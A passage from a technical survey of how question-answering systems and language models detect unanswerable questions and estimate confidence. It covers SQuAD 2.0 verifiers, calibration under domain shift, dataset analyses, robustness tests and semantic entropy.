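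They tried three designs for the verifier. The first used OpenAI's GPT, an early pretrained language model, to read the sentence, the question and the answer as a single sequence. The second matched the words of the sentence with those of the question. The third combined the two. The system averaged the no-answer probabilities from the reader and the verifier, then abstained if the average exceeded a threshold tuned for F1.

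Sun and colleagues thought it wasteful to train two models for tasks that call for the same understanding of the text. U-Net uses one network with three outputs:

- an answer pointer, which selects a span
- a no-answer pointer, which learns to select an artificial "universal node" placed between the question and the passage
- a verifier, which classifies the question as answerable or unanswerable from summaries of the question and the passage, together with the node

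The loss for an answerable question is the answer pointer's loss plus the verifier's. For an unanswerable question, the no-answer pointer's loss replaces the answer pointer's, and an extra term trains the network to locate the plausible wrong answer. All terms have equal weight. At test time, Sun and colleagues remove the no-answer pointer and use only the verifier to decide whether to abstain.

Zhang, Yang and Zhao (2020), in *Retrospective Reader for Machine Reading Comprehension*, returned to two separate models, by then using much stronger pretrained ones. Their system, Retro-Reader, has a "sketchy" module that learns only to classify questions as answerable or unanswerable. Its score is the output for "unanswerable" minus the output for "answerable". An "intensive" module learns to select spans and to judge answerability, with equal weight on the two losses. It also gives a score, the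 no-answer score minus the best span score. The system averages the two scores and abstains if the result exceeds a tuned threshold. (The paper states this last rule backwards, but its worked example abstains above the threshold.)

In that example, the passage calls Southern California the third most populated megalopolis in the United States, after the Great Lakes and Northeastern ones. The question asks for the second and third most populated after Southern California. ALBERT, the pretrained model on which Retro-Reader is built, answered with the Great Lakes and Northeastern megalopolises when it used only an ordinary threshold, while Retro-Reader abstained.

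### What the verifiers added

The table gives F1 on SQuAD 2.0 with and without the verifying components. ELECTRA is another pretrained model.

| System | Development F1 without | Development F1 with | Test F1 with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues' reader with ELMo | 73.7 | 74.8 | 74.2 |
| U-Net | 68.5 | 74.0 | 72.6 |
| Retro-Reader on ALBERT | 90.2 | 90.9 | 91.4 |
| Retro-Reader on ELECTRA | 90.6 | 91.3 | 92.1 |

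The corresponding exact-match scores on the test set were 71.7, 69.2, 88.1 and 89.6. A combination of several U-Nets reached 75.0 F1.

A verifier helped weaker readers more. Hu and colleagues' best verifier added only 1.1 F1 points to their own reader with ELMo, but it raised the F1 of DocQA, Clark and Gardner's reader, from 64.8 to 69.2. With a cut-off of 0.5, the combined verifier alone correctly judged whether a question was answerable 76.2% of the time, compared with 77.0% for the reader alone and 78.6% for the two together. The gain probably came from the reader and verifier making different mistakes.

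Removing other parts of U-Net hurt performance less than removing the verifier. F1 fell by 2.6 points without the universal node and by 1.1 points without the training on plausible wrong answers.

These experiments also help show whether one model should learn both to select answer spans and to detect unanswerable questions. Sun and colleagues found that U-Net's classifier judged answerability correctly for 67.1% of questions when trained alone and 80.2% when trained together with the pointers, so learning where answers are helped it learn whether there was one. Joint training did not improve span selection, which scored 85.1 F1 on its own and 84.8 with joint training. Hu and colleagues found that the two tasks can interfere when they share a softmax. Removing the separate no-answer loss from their reader with ELMo lowered its score by 2.3 points, while removing the extra span loss lowered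 it by 0.2. The results are compatible if the tasks benefit from a shared representation of the text but not from a shared set of probabilities.

Some of Retro-Reader's gain came simply from having two models. Combining two ordinary copies of ALBERT raised development F1 from 90.2 to 90.6, more than half of Retro-Reader's improvement to 90.9. *BERT++*, a Stanford student report by Yuan, found that adding a no-answer output and Clark and Gardner's loss to the smaller version of BERT raised F1 from 74.5 to 75.2 on about half of the development set. A system with a verifier reached 80.2, but it used the larger version of BERT, so the comparison does not separate the verifier's effect from that of model size.

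### Higher F1 with more hallucinations

F1 does not show whether a verifier prevents hallucinations, but Hu and colleagues also published a table of all their system's outcomes on the development set, each as a percentage of all questions. Risk is calculated from those percentages, and any answer that does not exactly match a reference answer counts as wrong.

| Outcome | Reader without the extra losses | Reader with the extra losses | Reader and verifier |
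|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 31.5 | 31.2 | 32.5 |
| Wrong answer to an answerable question | 5.6 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| Answer to an unanswerable question | 11.8 | 9.9 | 10.3 |
| Abstention on an unanswerable question | 38.3 | 40.2 | 39.8 |
| Abstention on an answerable question | 12.8 | 13.2 | 10.9 |
| Risk | 35.6 | 33.0 | 34.1 |

The extra training losses reduced hallucinations. When Hu and colleagues then added the verifier, answers to unanswerable questions rose slightly, from 9.9% to 10.3% of all questions. The verifier improved F1 because the system abstained less often on answerable questions. Without ELMo the pattern was stronger, with answers to unanswerable questions rising from 10.2% to 11.8%.

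The verifier could still help prevent hallucinations. Hu and colleagues also plotted precision against recall at different thresholds, and the system with the verifier had the best precision wherever recall was below 80%. A developer could therefore have chosen a stricter threshold and used the verifier to make fewer errors. Because the threshold was tuned for F1, the verifier led the system to answer more questions instead.

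Some types of unanswerable question were overrepresented among the remaining hallucinations. Of the 50 that Hu and colleagues examined, none involved negation and 8% involved antonyms, compared with 9% and 20% of the sample that Rajpurkar and colleagues had inspected. Questions with an impossible condition made up 14% of the errors, compared with 4% of that sample, and "other neutral" questions made up 32%, compared with 24%. A single word often reveals a negation or an antonym, whereas in the "other neutral" cases the system has to notice that something is missing. With only 50 errors, the exact percentages are uncertain.

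Zhang and colleagues report a better result for preventing hallucinations. On the unanswerable development questions, ALBERT abstained 91.4% of the time and Retro-Reader 92.4%, while F1 on the answerable questions rose from 89.0 to 89.4. However, a second table in the paper lists ALBERT's recall on the same unanswerable questions as 93.4%, which would make Retro-Reader worse than the baseline on them. With BERT as the underlying model, abstention on unanswerable questions rose more, from 83.0% to 85.2%, but F1 on answerable questions fell from 80.3 to 79.6, so at least part of the change came from a greater overall tendency to abstain.

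### How systems passed the human score

Stanford University's leaderboard shows that scores rose quickly. Humans scored 86.83 for exact match and 89.45 for F1. An ensemble combines several trained models.

| Date | System | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 August 2018 | Hu and colleagues' reader and verifier | 71.77 | 74.30 |
| 5 November 2018 | F-Net | 74.79 | 77.99 |
| 8 November 2018 | BERT | 80.01 | 83.06 |
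| 15 January 2019 | BERT-based ensemble from Microsoft | 85.08 | 87.62 |
| 15 March 2019 | BERT-based ensemble with a verifier, from Layer 6 AI | 86.73 | 89.29 |
| 20 March 2019 | BERT-based ensemble from the Harbin Institute of Technology and iFLYTEK | 87.15 | 89.47 |
| 20 July 2019 | RoBERTa | 86.82 | 89.80 |
| 16 September 2019 | ALBERT | 88.11 | 90.90 |
| 5 April 2020 | Retro-Reader ensemble | 90.58 | 92.98 |
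| 4 June 2021 | IE-Net ensemble | 90.94 | 93.21 |

The ensemble of 20 March 2019 was the first system to score higher than humans on both exact match and F1. RoBERTa, a single model, beat the human F1 score that July but fell short of the human exact match score by about one question out of 8,862. An anonymous single model called UPM beat both human scores six days later.

Better pretrained models produced most of this progress. BERT beat the best earlier system by 5.1 points using only the classification token and a tuned threshold, and ALBERT added almost eight more. Verifiers added about one point or less to readers built on these models, but remained common among the leading entries.

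A score above the human one is also a poor measure of how often a system hallucinates. The leaderboard shows only exact match and F1, which don't separate wrong answers from unnecessary abstentions. The systems also had an advantage over the human workers, because developers had tuned the systems' thresholds on a development set with almost the same share of unanswerable questions as the test set. Retro-Reader on ALBERT scored above people on the test set, but on the development set it answered 7.6% of the unanswerable questions, or about 450.

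## Testing SQuAD-trained systems on other questions

Systems passed the human score on SQuAD 2.0 by answering questions that crowdworkers wrote in the same way as the training questions. Real users ask about other kinds of text, usually without having read it first. A threshold that works well on SQuAD may let through many more wrong answers on users' questions.

### A SQuAD reader on a mixture of datasets

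*Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) measured this with a BERT reader trained only on SQuAD 1.1. The system had to answer or abstain on each question in a mix of 4,000 from SQuAD and 4,000 from one of five other datasets. Besides NewsQA and Natural Questions, these were TriviaQA and SearchQA, which pair quiz questions with web snippets, and HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts. In the versions used, every question supposedly has an answer in its passage, so the experiment covers C and W questions but not U questions.

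The reader, when it had to answer every question, was right on 81% of those in SQuAD, between 40% and 48% in four of the other datasets, and 18% in SearchQA. Abstaining on all unfamiliar questions would therefore lose many correct answers.

The simplest confidence score is the softmax probability of the reader's chosen span, which Kamath and colleagues call MaxProb. They compared it with a calibrator, a separate classifier that predicts whether the reader's answer is right. Theirs was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and it used seven features:

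- the length of the passage
- the length of the reader's answer
- the reader's five highest softmax probabilities, as five separate features

The calibrator does not take the words of the question or the passage as input. It was trained on 1,600 SQuAD questions not used to train the reader and 1,600 questions from one of the other datasets. The test mixed SQuAD with a different one of those datasets, because a developer can collect some unfamiliar questions in advance but cannot foresee every kind. The results below are averages over all 20 ways of choosing the two non-SQuAD datasets.

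| Confidence score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| MaxProb, after the reader also trained on the extra dataset | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and the extra dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking of the original reader's answers | 74.9% | 66.6% |

On 8,000 questions, the best calibrator in the table would answer about 630 more than MaxProb at the same 80% accuracy. A calibrator trained only on SQuAD achieved about two-thirds of that gain. The best calibrator still fell far short of a perfect ranking, especially at 90% accuracy.

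Kamath and colleagues also tried a method that takes more computation. They ran the reader 30 times on each question, each time with a different random part of the network switched off. Averaging the probabilities raised MaxProb's coverage at 80% accuracy to 57.5%, and adding information from these runs to the calibrator raised its coverage to 60.0%.

### Why confidence stays high on unfamiliar text

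MaxProb is lower on average for unfamiliar questions, but not by enough to match the reader's drop in accuracy. At a MaxProb of 0.6, the reader was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and about 45% of the time on the other datasets. A system that uses a single threshold therefore abstains too often on SQuAD questions and not often enough on the rest.

This result depends on the mixture of questions. When all the test questions came from SQuAD, or all from another dataset, the calibrator did almost no better than MaxProb. In a mixed test set, poor calibration distorts the ranking because the score is too high for one group of questions and too low for the other.

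A likely reason for the high probabilities is that a softmax only compares spans within one passage. A span of the right type that is close to words from the question fits SQuAD's shortcut, and can therefore score far above the other spans in an unfamiliar passage, even though the shortcut is less reliable there. The SQuAD reader had no training examples that would teach it to lower its confidence in such cases.

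Confidence was low on SQuAD because the reader trained with one reference answer per question, while the test accepted any of several. When Kamath and colleagues removed the extra reference answers, MaxProb became well calibrated on SQuAD but remained overconfident elsewhere.

They then removed features from the calibrator to see which ones mattered. Removing all five softmax probabilities lowered coverage at 80% accuracy from 56.1% to 24.6%, but removing only the highest one lowered it by less than a point. Removing passage length lowered coverage to 51.7%. Longer passages have more spans that could be wrong. Passage length also partly indicates which dataset a question came from, because typical lengths differ between datasets, so the calibrator might help less if familiar and unfamiliar passages were equally long.

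Its benefit also depended on which unfamiliar questions it was trained on. Training on TriviaQA examples helped on SearchQA, and vice versa, since both use web snippets. No dataset helped much on HotpotQA.

### Predicting errors and detecting unanswerable questions

Kamath and colleagues found very little connection, in either direction, between a system's ability to predict its own errors and its ability to notice unanswerable questions.

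They first replaced the reader with one trained on SQuAD 2.0, to see whether training on unanswerable questions would improve its confidence estimates on answerable ones. The area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better, hardly changed. It fell from 18.47 to 18.38 with the calibrator and rose from 20.54 to 20.81 with MaxProb.

Kamath and colleagues then gave the original reader 4,000 questions from the SQuAD 2.0 development set and treated low confidence as a prediction that a question was unanswerable. Even with the threshold that maximised exact match, the calibrator scored 54.0 and MaxProb 53.1. Always abstaining would have scored 48.9 by their figures, but it scores 50.1 on the full development set, so the real margin may be even smaller. If the reader kept its 81% accuracy on answerable questions, a perfect detector would have raised the score to about 90.

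The features explain much of the failure. An unanswerable SQuAD 2.0 question comes with a familiar type of passage and a span that looks like an answer, so its passage length, answer length and softmax probabilities can all resemble those of an easy question. Low confidence can indicate that several spans score similarly, but in the whale passage "Bald Eagle Protection Act" may score well above the others. The experiment doesn't rule out a score that could detect such questions, because this reader had never trained on any. BERT's no-answer score, for example, is learned from labelled unanswerable questions.

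The two problems also overlap on some questions labeled answerable. Kamath and colleagues inspected 100 TriviaQA questions on which the calibrator had abstained although the reader's answer was correct. In 25% of them, the passage did not contain enough evidence for the answer, so abstaining was reasonable. Such questions occur because TriviaQA's passages were matched to questions automatically.

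### Questions from people who had not read the text

SQuAD 2.0's crowdworkers wrote their questions while looking at the paragraph. In Natural Questions and TyDi QA, the questions came before the text. Native speakers of 11 languages wrote the TyDi QA questions, which they could not answer themselves. For both datasets, annotators then looked for an answer to each question on one Wikipedia page. They found none for 50% of the training questions in Natural Questions and 60% in TyDi QA.

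To find out why, Asai and Choi (2020), in *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, examined 800 questions that annotators had unanimously marked as unanswerable. They took 450 English questions from Natural Questions and 350 questions from TyDi QA in Bengali, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Telugu. The TyDi QA column below combines the results for these five languages.

| Reason | Example from Natural Questions | Natural Questions | TyDi QA |
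|---|---|---|---|
| The fact is not on the page | When the second season of *This Is Us* came out on DVD | 25% | 61% |
| The answer needs a longer explanation | The difference between two breeds of mountain dog | 20% | 7% |
| The answer combines several passages | How many Indian states have an international border | 6% | 15% |
| Invalid question | "the judds love can build a bridge album" | 38% | 8% |
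| False premise | Which Harry Potter film came out in 2008 | 3% | 2% |
| The annotator missed an answer | Who played Will Smith's girlfriend in *Independence Day* | 8% | 7% |

Asai and Choi classify the first three rows as failed retrieval, which accounts for 51% of the Natural Questions sample and 83% of the TyDi QA sample. The label fits the first row best. The questions in the next two rows are unanswerable partly because the answer must come from a single paragraph.

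Most of the missing facts were available elsewhere. Of 119 such questions from Natural Questions, Asai and Choi found answers to 22% on another Wikipedia page and to 76% on a different website. For the Japanese questions, two-thirds of the answers were on another Wikipedia page. These questions are unanswerable only from the page supplied, so a better search would help more than abstaining. The researchers could not find answers to a few questions anywhere, including one in Bengali about the name of the scientist Abdus Sattar Khan's father.

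The 3% figure for false premises is far below the 30% that Kim and colleagues found in the same dataset. Most of the gap is probably due to their looser definition, which a question paired with the wrong page can easily meet even if everything the question assumes is true.

Asai and Choi also tested how well classifiers could predict whether a question was answerable, with and without the text.

| Accuracy | Natural Questions | TyDi QA | SQuAD 2.0 |
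|---|---|---|---|
| Always choosing the commonest label | 58.9% | 58.2% | 50.0% |
| Question only | 72.7% | 70.2% | 63.0% |
| Question and text | 82.5% | 79.4% | 94.1% |

The SQuAD 2.0 questions were the hardest to judge from their wording alone but the easiest once the system had the paragraph. The crowdworkers had evidently disguised them well, but a system can often find the altered detail by comparing the question with one short paragraph. A Natural Questions page averages 131 paragraphs, and the question may be partly answerable or unclear. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because each dataset had a different reader (Retro-Reader for SQuAD 2.0). Human disagreement also limits the scores. On Natural Questions, two annotators agreed about answerability only 79% of the time, so a score of 82.5% may leave little room for improvement.

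Vague and incomplete queries were the easiest to detect. The Natural Questions system failed to detect 7% of the invalid questions, compared with 24% of the factual questions whose answer was not on the page. One of these factual questions asked who sang "Angel of My Life", and the page was about Billy Joel's song "My Life". The system answered "Billy Joel" with high confidence. This resembles the mistake in the whale passage, but here the mismatch was not deliberate. Search systems also supply such passages when they find a page on a similar but different subject.

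### Questions about privacy policies

Questions about a single kind of document can be unanswerable for very different reasons. For *Question Answering for Privacy Policies*, Ravichander, Black and colleagues (2019) showed crowdworkers the app-store pages of 35 mobile apps, but not their privacy policies. The workers wrote 1,750 questions for an imagined, trusted privacy assistant. Experts with legal training then looked for answers in the policies and explained why 573 of the questions were unanswerable.

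The researchers report the reasons in stages, as shares of successively smaller groups. Converted to shares of all 573 questions, they are:

| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| The question is incomprehensible | 4% |
| It has nothing to do with privacy, such as how much space the app takes up | 16% |
| It concerns privacy but is outside the scope of a policy, such as whether the company has had a data breach | 32% |
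| It is within scope but vague or ambiguous | 15% |
| It is clear, and a policy could be expected to answer it, but this one does not | 31% |
| It is clear and reasonable, but policies rarely cover it | 1% |

Only the questions in the fifth row (31%) closely resemble SQuAD 2.0's questions about omitted facts. For these, "the policy does not say" is a useful answer, since a user may want to know that an app's policy doesn't state how long the app keeps data. The same reply to a question about past data breaches would be true but unhelpful, because the user would need to look in a news report. Ravichander and colleagues criticize earlier work, including SQuAD 2.0, for treating all unanswerable questions alike.

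They checked 100 unanswerable questions from Natural Questions, and their results broadly agree with Asai and Choi's. Thirty-four were not questions, were incomplete or vague, or referred to something unstated (such as "here"). Two had false presuppositions, although the dataset's annotators had already tried to filter such questions out.

The wording of a question about a privacy policy gives some indication of whether the policy answers it. A BERT classifier given only the question predicted answerability correctly 81% of the time, compared with about 75% for calling every question answerable.

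### Does training on SQuAD 2.0 transfer?

SQuAD 2.0 would still be valuable if it taught a general habit of checking whether the text supports an answer. Sulem, Hay and Roth (2021), in *Do We Know What We Don't Know?*, tested this with very simple questions. They took sentences from ACE, a collection of texts with labelled events, and asked where or when an event happened. The questions fell into three groups:

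- 238 had an answer in the sentence.
- 250 had no answer, but the sentence contained a place or time that could be mistaken for one. For "She went to Mexico after she lost her seat in the 1997 election", the question was where the loss happened.
- 246 had no answer and no candidate of the right type. For "He was arrested for his crimes", the question was when the arrest happened.

The large version of BERT, trained on SQuAD 2.0, abstained on 78.4% of the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0's development set. It abstained on only 20.8% of the new questions with a tempting candidate and 28.5% of those without one. So it usually answered questions like the one about the arrest, even when the sentence mentioned no time.

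SQuAD 2.0's question writers had to make sure the passage contained a plausible wrong answer, so systems trained on it see few passages without a candidate answer. That may explain part of the failure, but not why the score was even lower when there was a candidate. The test questions were also stilted ("Where is the loss?"), and F1 on the answerable ones was only 62.4, so the unfamiliar style probably lowered scores too.

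Sulem and colleagues got much better results by first training BERT on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labeled by whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). Abstention rose to 46.4% on questions with a tempting candidate and to 75.6% on those without one. The neutral label seems to have been important. When the researchers merged it with entailment, abstention was only 26.0% and 47.2%. Yet this version scored highest of all on SQuAD 2.0, so a developer choosing between the models by that score would have picked the worse one for these questions.

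### Surface cues

A model can do well on SQuAD 2.0 partly by learning the habits of the people who wrote its questions. Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, found that 85% of training questions containing "n't" and 89% of those containing "never" were unanswerable, compared with 33% of all training questions. In four other datasets, the share was below 50% for both words.

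They then negated every test question, turning "Who was the Norse leader?" into "Who wasn't the Norse leader?". The reader trained on SQuAD 2.0 kept its original answer less than 3% of the time, while readers trained on the other datasets kept theirs between 48% and 94% of the time. A reader that had only learned to abstain when it saw "n't" would behave the same way, so this result doesn't show that the SQuAD 2.0 reader understood negation. Abstaining on that cue may also explain why Hu and colleagues found no negated questions among the 50 hallucinations they examined.

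Another test separates the two explanations better. In *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension*, Tran, Do and colleagues (2023) left the questions unchanged and added a misleading sentence to the passage. For example, one question asked which choice is typically left independent, and the passage gave the answer, "encoding". The added sentence repeated most of the question's words but said the "base64" choice is left "not independent". The correct answer was still in the passage, but F1 for three models trained on SQuAD 2.0 fell by 57 to 61 points. On 38% to 45% of the questions, the models switched from a right answer to abstaining. Tran and colleagues suggest that the models find the sentence that shares the most words with the question and judge answerability from that sentence alone.

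Systems can also give the same answer after a change to the question makes it unanswerable. In *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020) gave BERT a passage in which the Spanish capture Fort Caroline and rename it San Mateo. BERT answered "San Mateo" with 98% probability when asked what Fort Caroline was renamed to after the Spanish attack. When they replaced "Fort Caroline" in the question with "Robert Oppenheimer", it gave the same answer with 99% probability.

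Welbl and colleagues used a program to search for altered questions that made BERT more confident in its original answer. The program replaced names in a question with others of the same type, drawn from a pool of about 5,000 per type. With one replacement and 32 candidates, the search succeeded for 34% of the questions that BERT had answered. With up to six replacements and 256 candidates at each step, it succeeded for 54.7%. Replacing ordinary words with others of the same part of speech succeeded for up to 95%, but many of the resulting questions made no sense.

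The researchers inspected 100 successful changes of each kind and found that 84% of the name replacements and 51% of the word replacements produced a proper question that was unanswerable or had a different answer. After discounting the invalid replacements, the more thorough name search found a real failure for slightly under half of the questions. This is a worst-case figure because the program needed only one success among many attempts. A random name change would mislead the model much less often. Still, BERT failed to detect some name changes even after training on SQuAD 2.0, which contains many entity swaps.

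### Where unanswerable training questions help

Training on SQuAD 2.0 still has some value despite these failures. With one replacement and 32 candidates, Welbl and colleagues' search succeeded for 70% of questions when BERT had trained on SQuAD 1.1, about twice the rate when it had trained on SQuAD 2.0. They note that the comparison is hard to interpret because a model trained on SQuAD 1.1 cannot abstain.

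Tran and colleagues tested for wrong answers more directly by adding misleading sentences like those of Jia and Liang to the passages of answerable questions. Readers trained on SQuAD 1.1 switched from a right answer to a wrong one on 25% to 29% of the questions. Those trained on SQuAD 2.0 did so on only 8% to 11%, but they switched from a right answer to abstaining on another 15% to 21%. Their F1 was lower as a result, but they gave far fewer new wrong answers, which is an improvement for preventing hallucinations.

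When forced to choose a span, models trained on SQuAD 2.0 also found the right answer under attack more often than those trained on SQuAD 1.1. RoBERTa's F1 under attack was 75.1 after training on SQuAD 2.0, compared with 70.5 after SQuAD 1.1. The SQuAD 2.0 models also did better under attack on four of the five other datasets, all except HotpotQA. Averaged over all five, they scored 42.3 under attack, compared with 39.3 for the SQuAD 1.1 models, but slightly lower on the unaltered passages, at 53.7 compared with 54.5.

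This is compatible with the lack of improvement that Kamath and colleagues found. Unanswerable questions train a model to reject a span that nearly fits, which it must do when someone inserts a misleading sentence. They don't train it to estimate how reliable its scores are on an unfamiliar kind of text.

Training on more varied unanswerable questions can remove some of the remaining weakness. Welbl and colleagues replaced names at random in training questions and labelled the results unanswerable. This reduced the success rate of their thorough name search from 54.7% of questions to 18.9%. Much of the improvement carried over to names not used in training, where the rate fell from 51.7% to 20.7%. Overall F1 stayed at 76.5, but it rose from 76.0 to 80.7 on unanswerable questions and fell from 77.1 to 72.2 on answerable ones. Some of the gain therefore probably came from abstaining more often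 in general.

### Transfer in language models

Recent experiments with large language models show a similar limit. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers, called probes, on the internal activations of six open-weight models to recognise unanswerable questions. They tested each probe on datasets it had not been trained on, including MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts. To make a question unanswerable, they replaced a paragraph containing one of those facts with a similar paragraph that lacked it.

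Probes trained on SQuAD 2.0 and tested on MuSiQue, or the reverse, had an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.90, compared with averages of 0.94 to 0.98 within a single dataset. In both datasets, the missing information should have been in the passage, and that similarity seems to matter. Using the same model layer, transfer between SQuAD 2.0 and maths problems with missing information gave AUROCs from 0.38, which is worse than guessing, to 0.94, depending on the model and the pair of datasets.

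*What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?* (2026) examined language-model agents that learn without retraining by storing lessons from earlier questions. Lessons from one dataset of unanswerable questions did not reliably help on another. They seemed to carry over a general tendency to respond in a certain way, but not the finer judgement of which questions to decline.

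A detector with a good AUROC on new questions may still need a different threshold. In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025), some detectors that appeared to transfer badly improved after a simple threshold adjustment, because their scores still ranked the questions usefully. Developers will therefore probably need some labelled examples of each new kind of question to set the threshold, even if the detector needs no further training.

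## Measuring confidence by asking the model several times

A reader model compares its no-answer score with the scores of a fixed set of spans. A large language model has no such set because it writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers therefore have to estimate its confidence from the token probabilities, the confidence it states, or the agreement among several answers. In most of the experiments below, the models had no passage to work from, so an answer counts as supported if it is factually correct.

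### Token probabilities and stated confidence

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated given the tokens before it, so longer answers tend to have lower probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a two-token answer has a probability of 0.81 and a ten-token answer 0.35. Developers can average the log-probabilities of the tokens instead. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes this method as fairly successful in practice but with little theoretical justification.

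Differences in wording make a model's confidence harder to measure. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" are the same answer, but a language model assigns a separate probability to each. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of naming Paris, spread evenly over six wordings. Each wording then has a probability of only 15%, so the model seems unsure even though it would name Paris nine times out of ten.

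Asking the model how confident it is avoids this problem, but Wen and colleagues report in their survey that stated confidence tends to be too high, and that models rarely express uncertainty even when they are wrong. Stated confidence can still be somewhat useful. In *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, Şenol (2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 5 Sonnet, on 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. Each model listed the facts it needed, rated its confidence in each from 0 to 1, and answered only if the average reached a threshold.

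Compared with ordinary step-by-step prompting, a threshold of 0.9 reduced wrong answers from 13.1% of all questions to 8.9%. It also reduced correct answers from 86.9% to 78.6%, so the models lost about two correct answers for each wrong one they avoided. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 reduced coverage only from 94.5% to 93.7%, because very few average ratings fell between those values.

### Semantic entropy

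The third approach is to ask the model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Semantic entropy, Farquhar and colleagues' version of this approach, measures how widely the answers are spread over different meanings.

First, the model generates ten answers at a temperature of 1. Temperature controls how often a model chooses less likely tokens, so the answers can differ. The model also generates one answer at a temperature of 0.1, which represents the answer a user would get. The researchers grade this answer.

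The next step is to group the ten answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, given the question. "Paris" entails "The capital of France is Paris" as a reply to "What is the capital of France?", but not on its own. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to make these judgements, comparing each new answer with one answer from each existing group.

The final step is to calculate the entropy over the groups:

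semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

Here *p* is the probability of a group. In the main version, it comes from the token probabilities of the answers in the group, rescaled so that the probabilities of all groups sum to one. In the "discrete" version, it is the group's share of the samples. The discrete version needs only the text of the answers, and it performed about as well.

One of the paper's examples is a question about the target of the drug sotorasib. A model sometimes gave the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D. Suppose that six of ten samples name G12C, three name G12D and one names something else. The discrete semantic entropy is

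−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats,

where a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. If all ten answers differed in meaning, the result would be 2.30, and if all ten agreed it would be 0. A system that abstains above 0.5 would decline the sotorasib question. It would still answer if nine samples agreed and one did not, since a split of nine to one gives 0.33.

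The entropy describes the whole set of samples, not any particular answer. It would still be 0.90 if the answer shown to the user differed from all the other samples. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) make this objection in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* and instead count how many samples match the answer the system would give.

High entropy doesn't always indicate an error either. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when BSkyB launched its digital service, some samples gave 1 October 1998 and others only the year. The grouping step separated them, so the method flagged a correct answer. Some requests also have many correct answers, such as "Tell me a European capital", where grouping by entailment would separate London and Paris. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, who give this example, use a matching rule that can count equally correct answers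 as a match.

### What Farquhar and colleagues tested

The main experiment used six models: three sizes of LLaMA 2 Chat, two of Falcon Instruct, and Mistral Instruct. The questions came from TriviaQA, SQuAD 1.1, BioASQ (biomedicine), NQ-Open (Google queries) and SVAMP (school mathematics), with 400 test questions from each. The researchers withheld the passages because the models made too few errors when given them.

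Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790 for separating wrong answers from right ones. The alternatives did worse:

- Entropy calculated over exact wordings scored 0.691, so grouping by meaning added about 0.10.
- P(True) scored 0.698. This method shows the model its own sampled answers and takes the probability it gives to the main one being true.
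- A classifier trained on the model's hidden states to predict whether it had answered correctly scored 0.687.

Farquhar and colleagues limit their claim to what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They exclude errors that a model repeats, for example because its training data contained a common misconception. They chose SQuAD 1.1 over SQuAD 2.0 because, in their view, the unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 are built to induce mistakes and do not in practice cause confabulations. The 0.790 therefore describes how well semantic entropy separates C from W in the ten-question example, and is not evidence about U.

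### When the model repeats the same wrong answer

Suppose a language model reads the whale passage and is asked for the name of the 1937 treaty. It answers "Bald Eagle Protection Act" all ten times. The answers fall into one group, so *p* is 1 and the semantic entropy is 0. Ten correct answers to an easy question would also score 0. No threshold on agreement can reject the first case and accept the second, because agreement measures only how consistent the answers are.

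Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much this matters. They collected each model's wrong answers to questions from TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions, then sampled 15 more answers to each question the model got wrong. If all 15 meant the same as the original wrong answer, they called the error self-consistent. They tested detectors separately on self-consistent and varying errors, using equal numbers of each. The table gives the range of AUROCs over four models and both datasets.

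| Detector | Varying errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe on the model's hidden states | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same probe combined with one on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

The drop in semantic entropy's AUROC follows largely from the definition. If every error has an entropy of zero, a correct answer can at best tie with it, which limits the AUROC to about 0.5. The drop in the other rows is more informative because those detectors do not depend on samples disagreeing. Tan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which produces less variety than the 1.0 that Farquhar and colleagues used, so some of these errors would probably have varied across samples under the original method.

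The second model helps because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. On questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1-70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. In the combined detector, the second model reads the first model's answer, and a probe on the second model's hidden states gives another estimate of whether the answer is wrong.

Increasing model size doesn't seem to reduce self-consistent errors, in which a model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer. Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, the number of these errors stayed about the same or rose slightly as size increased, while errors that varied between samples became much less common. If that continues in the larger models now in use, checking whether answers agree will catch a shrinking share of the remaining errors.

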